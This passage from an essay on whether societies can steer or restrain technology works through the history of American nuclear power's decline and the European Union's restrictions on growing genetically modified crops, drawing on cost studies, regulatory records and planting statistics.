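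The charge is partly fair, because Mechanize's founders give no measure of how large an advantage must be. But they name one technology in advance, AI that can replace human workers entirely, and say that its creation is inevitable. They would be wrong if the world were able to build such AI but went without it for a very long time, so their claim can be disproved, though not yet. People who believe that societies steer technology also make their view impossible to disprove if they count every abandoned technology as restraint and every altered one as proof of Bauer's thesis.

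Drago also cites technologies that people sped up. Governments and investors who were worried about the climate funded renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels. The American space programme drew engineers into work that ordinary profit would not have supported for decades, and gave the makers of integrated circuits an early market. In both cases people chose a goal in advance and largely reached it, which is harder to attribute to luck than an invention's failure to appear.

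### One technology and the whole system

Ellul could accept nearly all of this, because his claim was about technology as a whole, which can grow in one field when it stops in another. Renewable energy fits his account, since it is a new technology that repairs the damage an old one caused. He would say that people had changed what they were building without changing how much they built or asking whether to continue.

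The best reply to Ellul is that he combines two claims, that technology as a whole keeps growing and that nobody chooses its direction. Solar panels are not evidence against the first claim, but they are evidence against the second, because governments deliberately pushed energy in one direction, and energy is a whole field rather than a single product. A society that cannot stop technology from growing but can change its direction still has some control. How much depends on whether every direction leads to the same outcome, and a single field cannot settle that.

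Ellul also argued that nobody can direct the system because nobody can see all of it. Bauer's account suggests that the system can correct itself without anyone directing the whole, if people object wherever a technology hurts them and developers respond. Bauer finds some sign that European societies have become quicker at this. The time from the first commercial uses to public controversy was about 20 years for nuclear energy, 12 to 15 for information technology and 8 to 10 for biotechnology. But these figures cover only three technologies, and they measure how soon people argued, not whether the argument changed anything. This kind of correction also works only on harms that somebody notices, and it does not set a goal for the system.

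Another answer is that small choices can have large effects. The economist Matt Clancy sets out the arguments for and against this view. Inventors explore an enormous number of possible technologies haphazardly, and the few that gain an early lead, often by accident, tend to attract more investment. If so, an early decision about one technology can redirect everything that later builds on it. But there may be few useful technologies, and inventors may be able to find them by many routes, in which case an early detour matters little. The electric car supports the first view if Taalbi and Nielsen are right that the timing of the grid decided the outcome. Even then, an outcome that depends on accident shows only that people have room to intervene, not that they are in control.

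Historians have often ignored the alternatives to the technologies that prevailed. *Counterfactual history and the history of technology*, published in Technology's Stories, argues that this omission implicitly endorses whatever prevailed. The book *Technologies in Decline* finds a similar bias towards innovation in social research, and calls for studies of the decline of whole socio-technical systems, meaning a technology together with the industries, rules and habits around it. Such studies would bear on Ellul's claim more directly than a list of cancelled weapons, because they would show whether a society can dismantle the connections through which, on his theory, techniques multiply.

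For many purposes, though, controlling individual technologies is enough. Someone who wants to stop a particular weapon from being built has no reason to object if its engineers design tractors instead. Ellul's objection matters in practice when the engineers move on to something just as dangerous.

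## Nuclear power: did choice or cost stop it?

Nuclear power stations make electricity from the heat of splitting atoms. In the early 1970s American officials expected them to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Utilities placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, and nobody in the United States started building another until 2013.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes this to the government, which kept tightening the rules until new plants were no longer profitable. Barnett and colleagues attribute it instead to the ready supply of substitutes. The two explanations are compatible, because if coal costs about as much as nuclear power, a government can make coal the cheaper option with rules that raise the cost of reactors by a fairly small amount.

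### How large the shortfall was

The official forecasts came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1972 it expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. A gigawatt is slightly less than the capacity of one large reactor. The country had 99 gigawatts when they wrote in 1994, and the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives the same figure for 2003. That is 12 percent of the low forecast and less than 7 percent of the high one.

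These forecasts are a poor guide to how much nuclear power would otherwise have been built. The AEC was promoting nuclear power, and most utilities predicted demand by extending the existing trend. Part of the shortfall arose because demand for electricity grew less than predicted. The share of electricity that came from reactors is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the size of the whole system. In 1973 the AEC projected a share of 55.8 percent by 2000. According to AI Impacts, the actual share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s, little more than a third of the AEC's projection.

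Orders are better evidence than forecasts, because utilities had to commit money to them. American utilities ordered 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and had cancelled about 110 by the early 1980s. Even if they had completed every reactor they ordered, the country would have had less than a third of the capacity in the AEC's low forecast, so most of the shortfall came from reactors that were never ordered.

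### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

American nuclear power was already in decline when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Orders had collapsed several years earlier. Montgomery and Quirk published these figures in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978), fourteen months before the accident.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
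| 1970 | 15 | 1 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 |

Utilities ordered 36 reactors a year from 1972 to 1974. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 13, or about three a year, and later cancelled or indefinitely deferred all of them. Orders had fallen by about 90 percent before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1975 the government cut its low forecast for nuclear capacity in 2000 from 850 gigawatts to 625, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By 1994 nobody had completed a reactor ordered after 1973.

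The accident may still have prevented a recovery. Reactor orders had always come in waves, falling from 31 in 1967 to 8 in 1969 before rising again, and in January 1978 Montgomery and Quirk could not say whether the latest fall was temporary or permanent. Utilities were still preparing to build many of the reactors they had already ordered. Regulators issued 15 construction permits in 1977 and 13 in 1978, but only 2 in 1979 and none in the next three years, according to the Energy Information Administration. They also stopped issuing operating licences for ten months after the accident.

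Cancellations came later than the fall in orders. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts 100 cancelled reactors by the end of 1982, 72 of them since 1977. Three Mile Island therefore cannot explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, but it may help to explain why they cancelled so many existing orders.

### Slower demand and expensive credit

The simplest explanation for the fall in orders is that the country needed fewer power stations of any kind. American demand for electricity grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, but by only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Over ten years, demand roughly doubles at the earlier rate but grows by less than a third at the later one. Utilities that had planned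 for doubling had too much capacity, and their margin over peak demand rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to 33 percent in 1982.

Utilities also found it harder to raise money. The interest rate on the safest corporate bonds rose from 5.5 percent in 1967 to 8.4 percent in 1976. At the beginning of the 1970s, almost 80 percent of utilities had one of the two highest credit ratings, but by the early 1980s fewer than a quarter did. Higher interest rates affect reactors more than coal plants because reactors cost more and take longer to build, and save money on fuel only once they are running. Montgomery and Quirk report that interest rose from roughly 17 percent of a reactor's cost toward 30 percent as construction times lengthened.

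Long construction times also make bad forecasts more expensive. By 1976 a new reactor took nine years to license and build, so a utility ordering one had to predict demand that far ahead. A coal plant took 40 to 50 percent less time. When demand became unpredictable, a cautious utility had reason to prefer coal even if both plants would produce electricity at the same cost.

The Energy Information Administration tallied the reasons utilities gave for the 100 cancellations, which often overlapped. Utilities blamed lower forecasts of demand for about half. A shortage of capital was the only reason given for 5 cancellations and a contributing reason for 39 others. Utilities cited changing regulations in 37 cases, but never as the only reason. They cited the better economics of other power sources in 18 cases, and a state's refusal to certify the plant in 6. The agency warned that a utility's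 stated reason was not necessarily the real one.

Slower growth in demand explains the timing of the collapse well, because orders fell just as growth did, but it doesn't explain why reactors fared so much worse than other plants. From 1972 to 1982 utilities cancelled about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity but only 23 gigawatts of fossil-fuel capacity. In the early 1980s they were still planning new coal plants, but no new reactors. According to the OTA chapter, cost was the biggest incentive to cancel reactors rather than coal plants. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a reactor rose more than fivefold between plants completed in 1971 and plants due in the 1980s, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled.

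### Why reactors became so expensive

Part of the increase was a correction, because reactors had never been as cheap as they seemed. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a plant at Oyster Creek for Jersey Central, a utility, at a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt of capacity. This was the first American reactor that a utility bought because it was cheaper than coal. General Electric, Westinghouse and others sold 13 plants on such "turnkey" terms by mid-1966 and paid for the overruns themselves. Later buyers paid the true costs. Reactors ordered in 1965 and 1966 cost about twice the original estimates, and the completed reactors that had been ordered in 1967 and 1968 cost two and a half to three times the estimates.

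Utilities learned this slowly, since it takes years to finish a reactor and find out what it cost. They placed the orders of the late 1960s with little experience to go on. Much of the boom therefore came from a mistake about prices, and utilities would probably have ordered fewer reactors once they discovered the mistake, even if nobody had opposed nuclear power.

But costs kept rising after the turnkey period. Montgomery and Quirk calculate that reactors finished in 1976 cost 136 percent more per kilowatt than those finished in 1972. Construction prices in general rose by 49 percent. General construction prices and interest rates alone would have raised the cost of reactors by perhaps 60 percent, so more than half of the increase must have come from something specific to nuclear power.

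For the years up to 1970, Montgomery and Quirk blame shortages in the construction and equipment industries and delays by overworked regulators. After 1970, they mostly blame changes caused by "intervenors", opponents who took part in licensing hearings. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider all the environmental effects of a reactor before licensing it. By October 1972, the trade press estimated that 48 plants had suffered construction delays. An earlier study by Bupp, which Montgomery and Quirk discuss, concluded that opponents had used licensing to raise the cost of a reactor to its owner until it matched what they believed the reactor cost society.

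Their own figures give some reason for caution about this, because licensing also slowed for reactors that nobody opposed. Utilities that applied for a construction permit in 1966 and met no opposition waited 8.7 months on average, and those that did so in 1970 waited 28.3 months. Opposed applications took longer in both years, 13.8 months and then 40.8, but most of the increase affected unopposed applications too. Only three applications went unopposed in 1970, so that average is rough, and opponents may have slowed even those by winning stricter rules for all plants.

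Later studies used longer records. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) calculated the cost of electricity from 99 American reactors. They argue that cost projections far from the historical median need better justification. Their study and others show that costs rose both before and after the Three Mile Island accident, so the safety rules that followed it cannot fully explain the increase.

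Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined whether reactors became cheaper to build with experience. The learning rate is the fraction by which the cost of the next unit falls each time the total capacity built doubles. Official guidelines for new reactors assume a rate of about 6 percent. The actual rate for 107 American reactors was −115 percent, meaning that each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Three doublings at that rate would make a reactor about ten times as expensive.

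The average could have hidden some designs that became cheaper with practice, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities built most. All four became more expensive, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Rules, wages and management also changed over those years, and the formula attributes their effects to experience, so the negative rate does not mean that building reactors made people worse at it.

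Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the rise in the cost of one standard design between 1976 and 1987 and found that 72 percent of it came from indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than the reactor itself. A government database lists several causes of these costs, including new safety rules, the builders' reactions to them, work that had to be redone and low morale. Bad management also contributed. One set of interviews found that construction workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, partly because tools and materials were missing or several crews were trying to work in the same place.

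The researchers estimated how much safety rules raised costs for only one part of a plant, the containment building, which is a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. Direct interference from safety inspections and similar requirements accounted for about 30 percent of the rise in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. The true share may be larger, because some of the design changes were also meant to improve safety. But the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of the plant in 1976 and 1987, so the 30 percent figure is not a reliable guide to the whole plant.

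If rising costs were intrinsic to nuclear power, costs should have risen everywhere. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in several countries, including Canada, Japan and India. Earlier studies had relied almost entirely on the United States and France and covered only 26 percent of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. The Breakthrough Institute, in a piece with the same title as the paper, presents the work as a response to critics who think rising costs are built into the technology. Koomey and others critiqued the study in the same journal, *Energy Policy* (Koomey Analytics, *Our journal article critiquing a recent Energy Policy article on nuclear costs*, 2016).

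Eash-Gates and colleagues also review evidence that cost trends differ between countries. Costs in Japan were stable between 1980 and 2011, partly because of supportive government policies, and costs in France fell when the same firm built the same model repeatedly. But most studies find that reactors became more expensive, even in countries that built them quickly. Rising costs seem common with this technology, though the size of the increase depends a good deal on how a country organizes and regulates the work.

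### When a rule raises a price

These studies cannot be used to divide the blame neatly between choice and cost, because choices caused some of the cost. Suppose that electricity from a reactor costs 100 and electricity from coal 110. A legislature then passes safety rules that raise the reactor's cost to 130, and the utility picks coal. The utility only compared prices, as Ellul would expect, but the legislature's choice of rules made coal cheaper.

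Now suppose the rules add only 5 and bad management adds 25. The reactor again costs 130 and the utility again picks coal, but repealing the rules would not change its choice, since the reactor would still cost 125. The same final price can therefore be evidence for choice or for cost, depending on how much of it the rules caused. The gap between nuclear and coal costs was probably small enough for this to matter. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, a 1974 AEC report held that nuclear power could stay competitive with coal if building costs rose by up to 40 percent. The OTA figures imply that reactor costs rose by about two thirds relative to those of coal plants.

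*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that American states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. High wages or expensive land should have affected both, so the difference points to local opposition, which in those years fell mainly on reactors because many leading environmentalists preferred coal. The study calls this evidence suggestive, and these states may have differed in other ways that affected only nuclear projects.

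It also matters whether anyone meant the rules to stop nuclear power, because a rule that ends a technology by accident is weak evidence that people can control technology. Bupp's intervenors wanted reactors to cost more, so they got roughly what they intended. But the AEC wrote many of the safety standards while trying to build up the industry. If its own rules helped to price reactors out of the market, it lost control of the technology it was responsible for.

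Government policy also helped nuclear power compete on price. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for a catastrophic accident, and the AEC subsidized early reactors. In the early 1970s, air-quality rules and new safety standards for miners made coal more expensive, which helps to explain why utilities ordered so many reactors in 1972 and 1973. A comparison of nuclear and coal prices without politics would have to exclude this help as well as the obstacles, and nobody knows what those prices would have been.

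Even a shortage of capital could be partly political, because state commissions decide what private utilities may charge. As the Energy Information Administration's report points out, a commission that wanted a new plant could make it affordable by letting the utility raise its rates. Commissions that refused were still making a decision, though often to protect customers from higher bills rather than to oppose nuclear power. In 1989 the GAO, Congress's audit office, named both increased costs and strong public opposition as the obstacles to a new plant.

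The American record is therefore mixed evidence against the claim that efficiency decides which technologies are used. Slower growth in electricity demand and the discovery of reactors' true cost would have ended the boom of the early 1970s by themselves, but they probably would not have stopped orders for so long. Rules, lawsuits and commissions raised the cost of reactors when coal was already a close rival, and this very likely changed some utilities' decisions. But no study has shown how many reactors utilities would have built under the rules of 1970.

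### What changed after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. The accident frightened people in other countries without immediately changing the cost of building a reactor there. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) use it to study the effect of fear and politics separately from cost.

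A study of 34 countries that had built nuclear plants compared how many operating reactors each country added per year before and after the Chernobyl accident. It controlled for lasting differences between countries, and some versions also controlled for income or for each country's own trend. After Chernobyl, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year. In the 15 democracies the drop was 0.7 to 1.2, from about one a year before the accident. In the other 19 countries it was between zero and 0.3.

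Makarin and colleagues think democracies reacted more because voters and interest groups there can influence approvals. Citizens can protest after a government has approved a plant, and regulators can add requirements during construction. The resulting delays raise the cost, so a political reaction to an accident can later look like an ordinary cost overrun.

The estimates' main weakness is that they count reactors in operation. If a country stops ordering reactors in 1978 and each one takes ten years to finish, it will stop adding reactors in 1988 whether or not there is an accident in 1986, but the method will count the change as an effect of Chernobyl. This is close to what happened in the United States, which had 90 of the 294 reactors in democracies in 1985. An abstract of related work by the same group, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes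 the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could have immediately affected plants that were nearly ready, but the estimates probably still attribute to Chernobyl some of the decline that began in the 1970s. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as only one factor.

The evidence from within two countries is better. In the United States, fossil fuel companies' donations to members of Congress were associated with more votes against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. The change was mainly in close votes. Fossil fuel firms also increased their donations by about 40 percent relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle, though this estimate is imprecise. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to give many more speeches against nuclear energy after Chernobyl, while members sponsored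 by other unions did not. The miners' union MPs did not speak more about hospitals or health, which they might have done if Chernobyl had simply made them worry about safety.

These results suggest that nuclear power's competitors took advantage of public fear. They don't show that a particular vote or speech stopped a reactor, and the British Parliament rarely voted on nuclear questions. If this account is right, people did influence the technology, but some of the most effective wanted to protect coal.

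### Decisions by vote and by law

A law that forbids reactors regardless of cost is better evidence of choice than a rule that makes them more expensive. In 1976 California prohibited new nuclear sites until the state had answers on fuel reprocessing and waste disposal and had studied putting reactors underground. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* records that a San Diego utility cancelled two reactors at Sundesert in 1978, while still waiting for a construction permit. The list doesn't include a reason, but the timing is consistent with the law having stopped them.

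The Californian law was written as a temporary condition, but it could last as long as the waste problem did. By 1994 the federal government had postponed the opening of a permanent waste store from 1998 to 2003 and then to 2010. A legislature that makes a technology wait until a hard problem is solved may delay it for decades without banning it.

Cost also influenced some decisions that look like pure choice. In 1989 Californian voters closed Rancho Seco, a working nuclear plant, partly because it had produced so little of the electricity it could have. The states that refused to certify six reactors cited reasons ranging from political opposition to low demand and cheaper alternatives. Utilities cancelled 100 reactors, so the states' refusals account for little of the American decline.

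Germany's decision after the meltdown at Fukushima in Japan is stronger evidence of choice. In 2011 Germany closed half of its nuclear plants. Construction costs could not have been the reason, because the plants were already built. A utility considering a new reactor has to compare the full price of building it with the price of a coal plant, but the owner of a finished reactor only has to pay for fuel, staff and repairs. The closures also count against the irreversibility claim, since these plants were already part of the national electricity supply.

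### What the closures cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the harm caused by the German closures. As Makarin and colleagues summarize the study, power stations burned more fossil fuel to replace the lost electricity, local air pollution rose significantly, and the cost to society was between three and eight billion euros a year. The study's results suggest that policymakers greatly overestimate the risk of nuclear accidents.

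Whether the closures were worth it depends on how much risk they removed. The emergency response and clean-up at Chernobyl cost about 68 billion dollars, not counting deaths, illness and abandoned land. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, the German closures would have to prevent a clean-up of that size every 8 to 23 years to pay for themselves. If including the other losses made the accident ten times as costly, the closures would have to prevent one every 85 to 227 years.

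Even the longer interval seems short for half of one country's reactors. Hundreds of reactors have operated worldwide since the 1950s, and only the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima reached the highest level on the international scale. On these numbers, the closures look like a mistake. Someone could still defend them if they cared a great deal about nuclear waste or expected the next accident to be much worse than the last.

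Makarin and colleagues offer a far larger estimate of the harm from the worldwide slowdown. They used satellite measurements to relate nuclear plants to air pollution between 2000 and 2020, then applied a standard estimate of how pollution shortens lives. They calculated that the decline after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain. They advise against taking the number literally. The calculation attributes the whole decline they measured to Chernobyl and does not subtract the harm from accidents that additional reactors might have had.

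Restraint may not even have made the remaining reactors safer. Makarin and colleagues find that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement because they had built so few new ones, and that these old reactors had more accidents. People who opposed new reactors for fear of an accident may therefore have increased the risk from old ones. If so, they used their control over the technology unwisely, but they still had it, since they did get fewer new reactors.

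Utilities in the United States spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors they cancelled by 1982. The Energy Information Administration concluded that finishing many of them could still have brought net economic benefits, mainly by replacing oil and gas plants. This is some evidence that a worthwhile technology went unused. But OTA judged that the cancellations were sensible in the short term, given how uncertain demand and construction costs had become.

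### Building elsewhere and building again

Worldwide nuclear capacity continued to rise after Chernobyl, though more slowly, according to GZERO Media (2026). Makarin and colleagues cite a count of 51 reactors under construction around 2019, only three of them in Western and Central Europe and two in the United States. They report that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about two billion dollars each.

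The Chinese figures suggest that reactors don't have to cost as much as they do in the United States. But the figures call for some caution, because Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that there is hardly any independently checked cost data from China, Japan or South Korea. Lower costs in China also wouldn't prove that safety rules made American reactors expensive, since wages, suppliers and builders' experience differ too. A country that stops building reactors for a generation, for example, loses its trained workers and has to train new ones.

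The American attempt to resume building reactors was expensive. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were supposed to cost 14 billion dollars, but by 2020 the estimate had reached 25 billion. Work there continued only after the federal government promised financial support. In South Carolina, two utilities abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after spending 9 billion. The first of the new Vogtle reactors began commercial operation in July 2023 and was the first newly constructed American unit in over 30 years, according to Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S*.

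*Nuclear Power in the USA*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says that no new reactor construction started in the country between 1977 and 2013, mainly because gas was cheaper and earlier projects had suffered delays. Congress never banned reactors in those years. By the time the Vogtle reactors were built, politics was a smaller obstacle than cost. The federal government was willing to help pay for them, but they still cost far more than planned.

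American restraint mostly shifted electricity generation to other fuels rather than moving reactors abroad. In the early 1980s, American utilities planned to complete about 43 gigawatts of coal plants between 1988 and 1991, but only 11 gigawatts of reactors, many of which they were likely to cancel. A utility that cancelled a reactor could not import the electricity from Asia, and nothing suggests that American restraint caused the growth in China.

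## Genetically modified crops in Europe: does a regional ban only move the technology?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA has been altered in a laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from another species. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. By 2025 farmers worldwide were growing them on 216 million hectares, about four times the area of France. The European Union (EU) had about 70,000 of those hectares, nearly all in Spain.

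Kelly argued that a technology banned in one country becomes concentrated elsewhere. GM crops are a better test of this than nuclear power, because a French pig farmer who cannot legally grow GM maize can still buy GM soybeans from Brazil.

### How governments blocked approvals

Nobody in the EU may plant a GM crop without an authorisation. The European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation* describes the main procedure. A company applies to one national government, whose experts write an assessment and send it to the other member states and to the Commission, the EU's executive. If any of them objects because of a risk, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives its opinion. The Commission then proposes a decision, and the member states vote on it. Approving or rejecting the proposal takes a qualified majority, normally 55 percent of the states with 65 percent of the population.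 If neither side has one, an appeal committee can vote again, and if that vote is also deadlocked, the Commission has to decide.

The Commission usually does decide on imports. In one case, EFSA had found a GM soybean as safe as the ordinary kind, but the member states could not agree on whether to authorise it. The Commission then authorised it for ten years, for food and animal feed but not for planting, according to a Commission notice republished by ZHAW, a Swiss university.

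Applications to plant GM crops have mostly stalled. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would hold up new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. No law imposed a moratorium, but the EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and May 2004.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which unduly delayed its own approval procedures. The panel also ruled against six member states that had banned crops the EU had already approved, because they had not based the bans on proper risk assessments. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe.

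The EU resumed approving imports, but the ruling had little effect on cultivation. One company had applied in 2001 to sell a maize called 1507 for planting. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, which still fell short of the majority needed to reject it. The decision then passed to the Commission, which has never approved the maize. Since 1998 the EU has approved only one new GM crop for planting, a starch potato that BASF dropped in 2012.

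That leaves MON 810, a maize with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through the stalks. The EU authorised it in 1998 for ten years. According to *Mon810 maize and teosinte hybridisation still unmonitored*, by Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, the Commission has never answered a 2007 request to renew the authorisation, so the maize is still legal. The same official inaction that has kept new GM crops out of European fields has therefore let farmers keep growing MON 810.

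### Two ways to opt out

Until 2015, a government that wanted to ban MON 810 generally had to cite new scientific evidence of a risk. Several did, including France, Germany and Austria, but their evidence did not persuade EFSA. Many of their concerns had little to do with safety, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave them two ways to ban cultivation without disputing the safety assessment.

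A government can ask for its territory to be left out of a crop's authorisation without giving a reason. If the company does not refuse within 30 days, the request counts as accepted. Governments can normally ask only while the EU is considering an application or renewal, but the directive also let them ask between April and October 2015 for crops that were already authorised.

If the company refuses, or the government never made a request, the government can pass its own ban. It needs compelling grounds, such as land use, farm policy, effects on the local economy or the need to keep GM material out of other products. The ban must be proportionate and not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. The government must also send the Commission a draft and wait 75 days for comments. By either route, a government can stop farmers from planting a GM crop but cannot ban trade in it.

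Most member states asked to be left out of the authorisation for MON 810 maize, and Monsanto, which then owned it, did not object. The company had little to lose, because hardly anyone was planting the maize in those countries.

Fidenato, an Italian farmer, planted MON 810 despite Italy's ban. The authorities ordered him to destroy the plants and fined him 50,000 euros, according to Agence Europe's *Member States may, under certain conditions, prohibit cultivation of GMOs* (2026). He challenged the penalties, and the Italian courts asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the opt-out procedure was valid. They were concerned it might restrict the free movement of goods and the freedom to run a business, or discriminate between farmers in different countries.

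The Court upheld the procedure and Italy's ban on 5 February 2026. Its reasoning, summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified organisms* (2026), relied heavily on the fact that Monsanto had not objected. Italy would have had to justify the ban only if the company had done so. The Court also held that the ban did not restrict the free movement of goods, since businesses could still import products containing MON 810 and consumers could still buy them.

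These imports helped the ban survive in court, though critics often cite them as proof that the bans are futile. A government that banned GM products as well as planting would have a much weaker case, both in the EU and at the WTO. The ruling also fits Winner's point about how few people make such choices, because under the law the company that sold the seed was asked for its consent, while the farmer who wanted to plant it had no say.

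### How much GM maize Europe grows

MON 810 reached its largest area, 148,628 hectares, in 2013, according to *Surfaces d'OGM semées dans l'UE* (Noisette, 2024). Nine countries grew it at its height. By 2016 it covered about 136,000 hectares in four countries: Spain, Portugal, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Only Spain and Portugal still grow it.

| Year | Spain (hectares) | Share of Spanish maize | Portugal (hectares) |
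|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 96,606 | 20.3% | 4,321 |
| 2022 | 67,620 | 15.6% | 2,290 |
| 2023 | 46,327 | 13.1% | 1,898 |
| 2024 | 69,149 | 17.6% | 962 |

The Spanish figures are estimates based on seed. The Ministerio de Agricultura, Pesca y Alimentación's *Estimación de la superficie total de variedades OMG cultivadas en España* (2024) assumes farmers sow 95,000 seeds per hectare. Its corrected total for 2024 is slightly higher, at 69,411 hectares.

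The national bans do not explain the decline since 2016, because none of the four countries that still grew MON 810 then had opted out. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives several other reasons for the small area planted in Spain. Water shortages led farmers to plant less maize overall, and the total area reached its lowest point in the 2023/24 season. Food manufacturers pay more for conventional maize. MON 810 is also obsolete, and seed companies have less and less reason to supply such a small market.

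The EU's failure to approve newer GM crops probably matters more today than the national bans. MON 810 protects only against corn borers, so a farmer without them has no reason to buy it. Nobody grows it in Romania, Sweden, Ireland, Finland or Estonia, even though those countries did not opt out.

It is hard to estimate how much land Europe would have planted with GM crops without the restrictions. The EU has roughly 9 million hectares of grain maize. If farmers everywhere had chosen MON 810 as often as Spanish farmers did in 2024, they would have planted about 1.6 million hectares, less than 1 percent of the world's GM area. That figure is probably too high for MON 810, since corn borers are not a serious problem everywhere, but far too low if the EU had also approved newer crops. Nearly all the maize, soybeans, rapeseed, cotton and sugar beet grown in the United States is GM. If European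 farmers had adopted GM varieties of these crops at the same rate, they might have planted about 20 million hectares, nearly a tenth of the current world total.

### Spain and France

Spain and France had the same EU authorisation for MON 810 maize, and the corn borer is a pest in both countries. In 2007, French farmers planted more than 20,000 hectares of it and Spanish farmers about 75,000. The French government banned it early in 2008. France's highest administrative court struck down the bans in 2011 and again in 2013, but the government issued a new one each time, and in 2014 parliament prohibited the cultivation of GM maize. By 2013 the Spanish area had grown to about 137,000 hectares, while France had none.

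Cost cannot easily explain this difference. A French farmer with corn borers had much the same reason to buy the seed as a Spanish one, and some French farmers were buying it before the ban. If the area planted in France had grown at the Spanish rate, it would have reached nearly 40,000 hectares by 2013. The countries differ in other ways, but the change in France came immediately after the ban. Spanish rules now require farmers to leave 20 metres between their GM maize and the French border.

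Spanish farmers are free to plant MON 810, and whether they do depends largely on whether corn borers are a problem locally. Aragon, Catalonia and Navarre, where the pest is endemic, had 90 percent of Spain's MON 810 area in 2024. Ellul's claim that efficiency determines which technologies people adopt fits this pattern quite well, but it does not explain why the crop disappeared from France.

### Imported feed

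Europe's livestock eat large quantities of imported GM crops. France imported an average of 3.6 million tonnes of soy a year between 2012 and 2021, or 54 kilograms per person, mostly from Brazil and Argentina. Noisette reports that about 95 percent of the soybeans grown in those two countries are GM. Spain imports nearly 6 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, almost all of it GM, according to Guerrero. France and Spain made opposite decisions about growing GM maize, but both rely on GM feed.

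The EU imported 8.9 million tonnes of soybeans between July 2025 and late March 2026, nearly half of them from the United States, according to Datagro's *Cumulative EU soybean imports for 2025/26 reach 8.921 million tons* (2026). It also imported 8.8 million tonnes of soybean meal between July and late December 2025, according to Tridge's *The European Union in the 2025/26 marketing year reduced the import* (2025). Both figures were 11 percent lower than in the same period a year earlier. However, eFeedLink (2026) reports that the EU used more soybean meal in 2024/25 than in any season since 2008/09, so the decline was from a high level.

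Most of these imports are not displacement, because Europe's restrictions did not cause them. European farmers have never grown much soy, and they were importing it long before anyone had modified it. The imports became GM when American and South American farmers switched to GM seed. Spain produced only 9,900 tonnes of soybeans in 2024, and Spanish pigs would still have eaten imported soy even if the EU had let farmers grow every GM crop. French farmers who had to give up MON 810 could plant conventional maize in the same fields, so the ban did not require anyone to grow MON 810 elsewhere.

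Europe's imports of GM feed show how little of the technology it controlled. Its governments kept GM crops out of most European fields but did not try very hard to keep them out of feed, which would have been expensive. Guerrero estimates that non-GM soybean meal makes up barely 2 percent of sales in Spain.

Europe had more control over what people ate directly. EU law requires labels on GM food, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals raised on GM feed. Most Spanish food manufacturers have removed GM ingredients to avoid the label, and few products in shops carry one. The rule therefore gave companies a reason to sell GM crops as feed, because shoppers would not see them.

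### Planting and research outside Europe

Europe's rules could also have reduced GM planting elsewhere, the opposite of displacement, if farmers abroad feared losing European customers.

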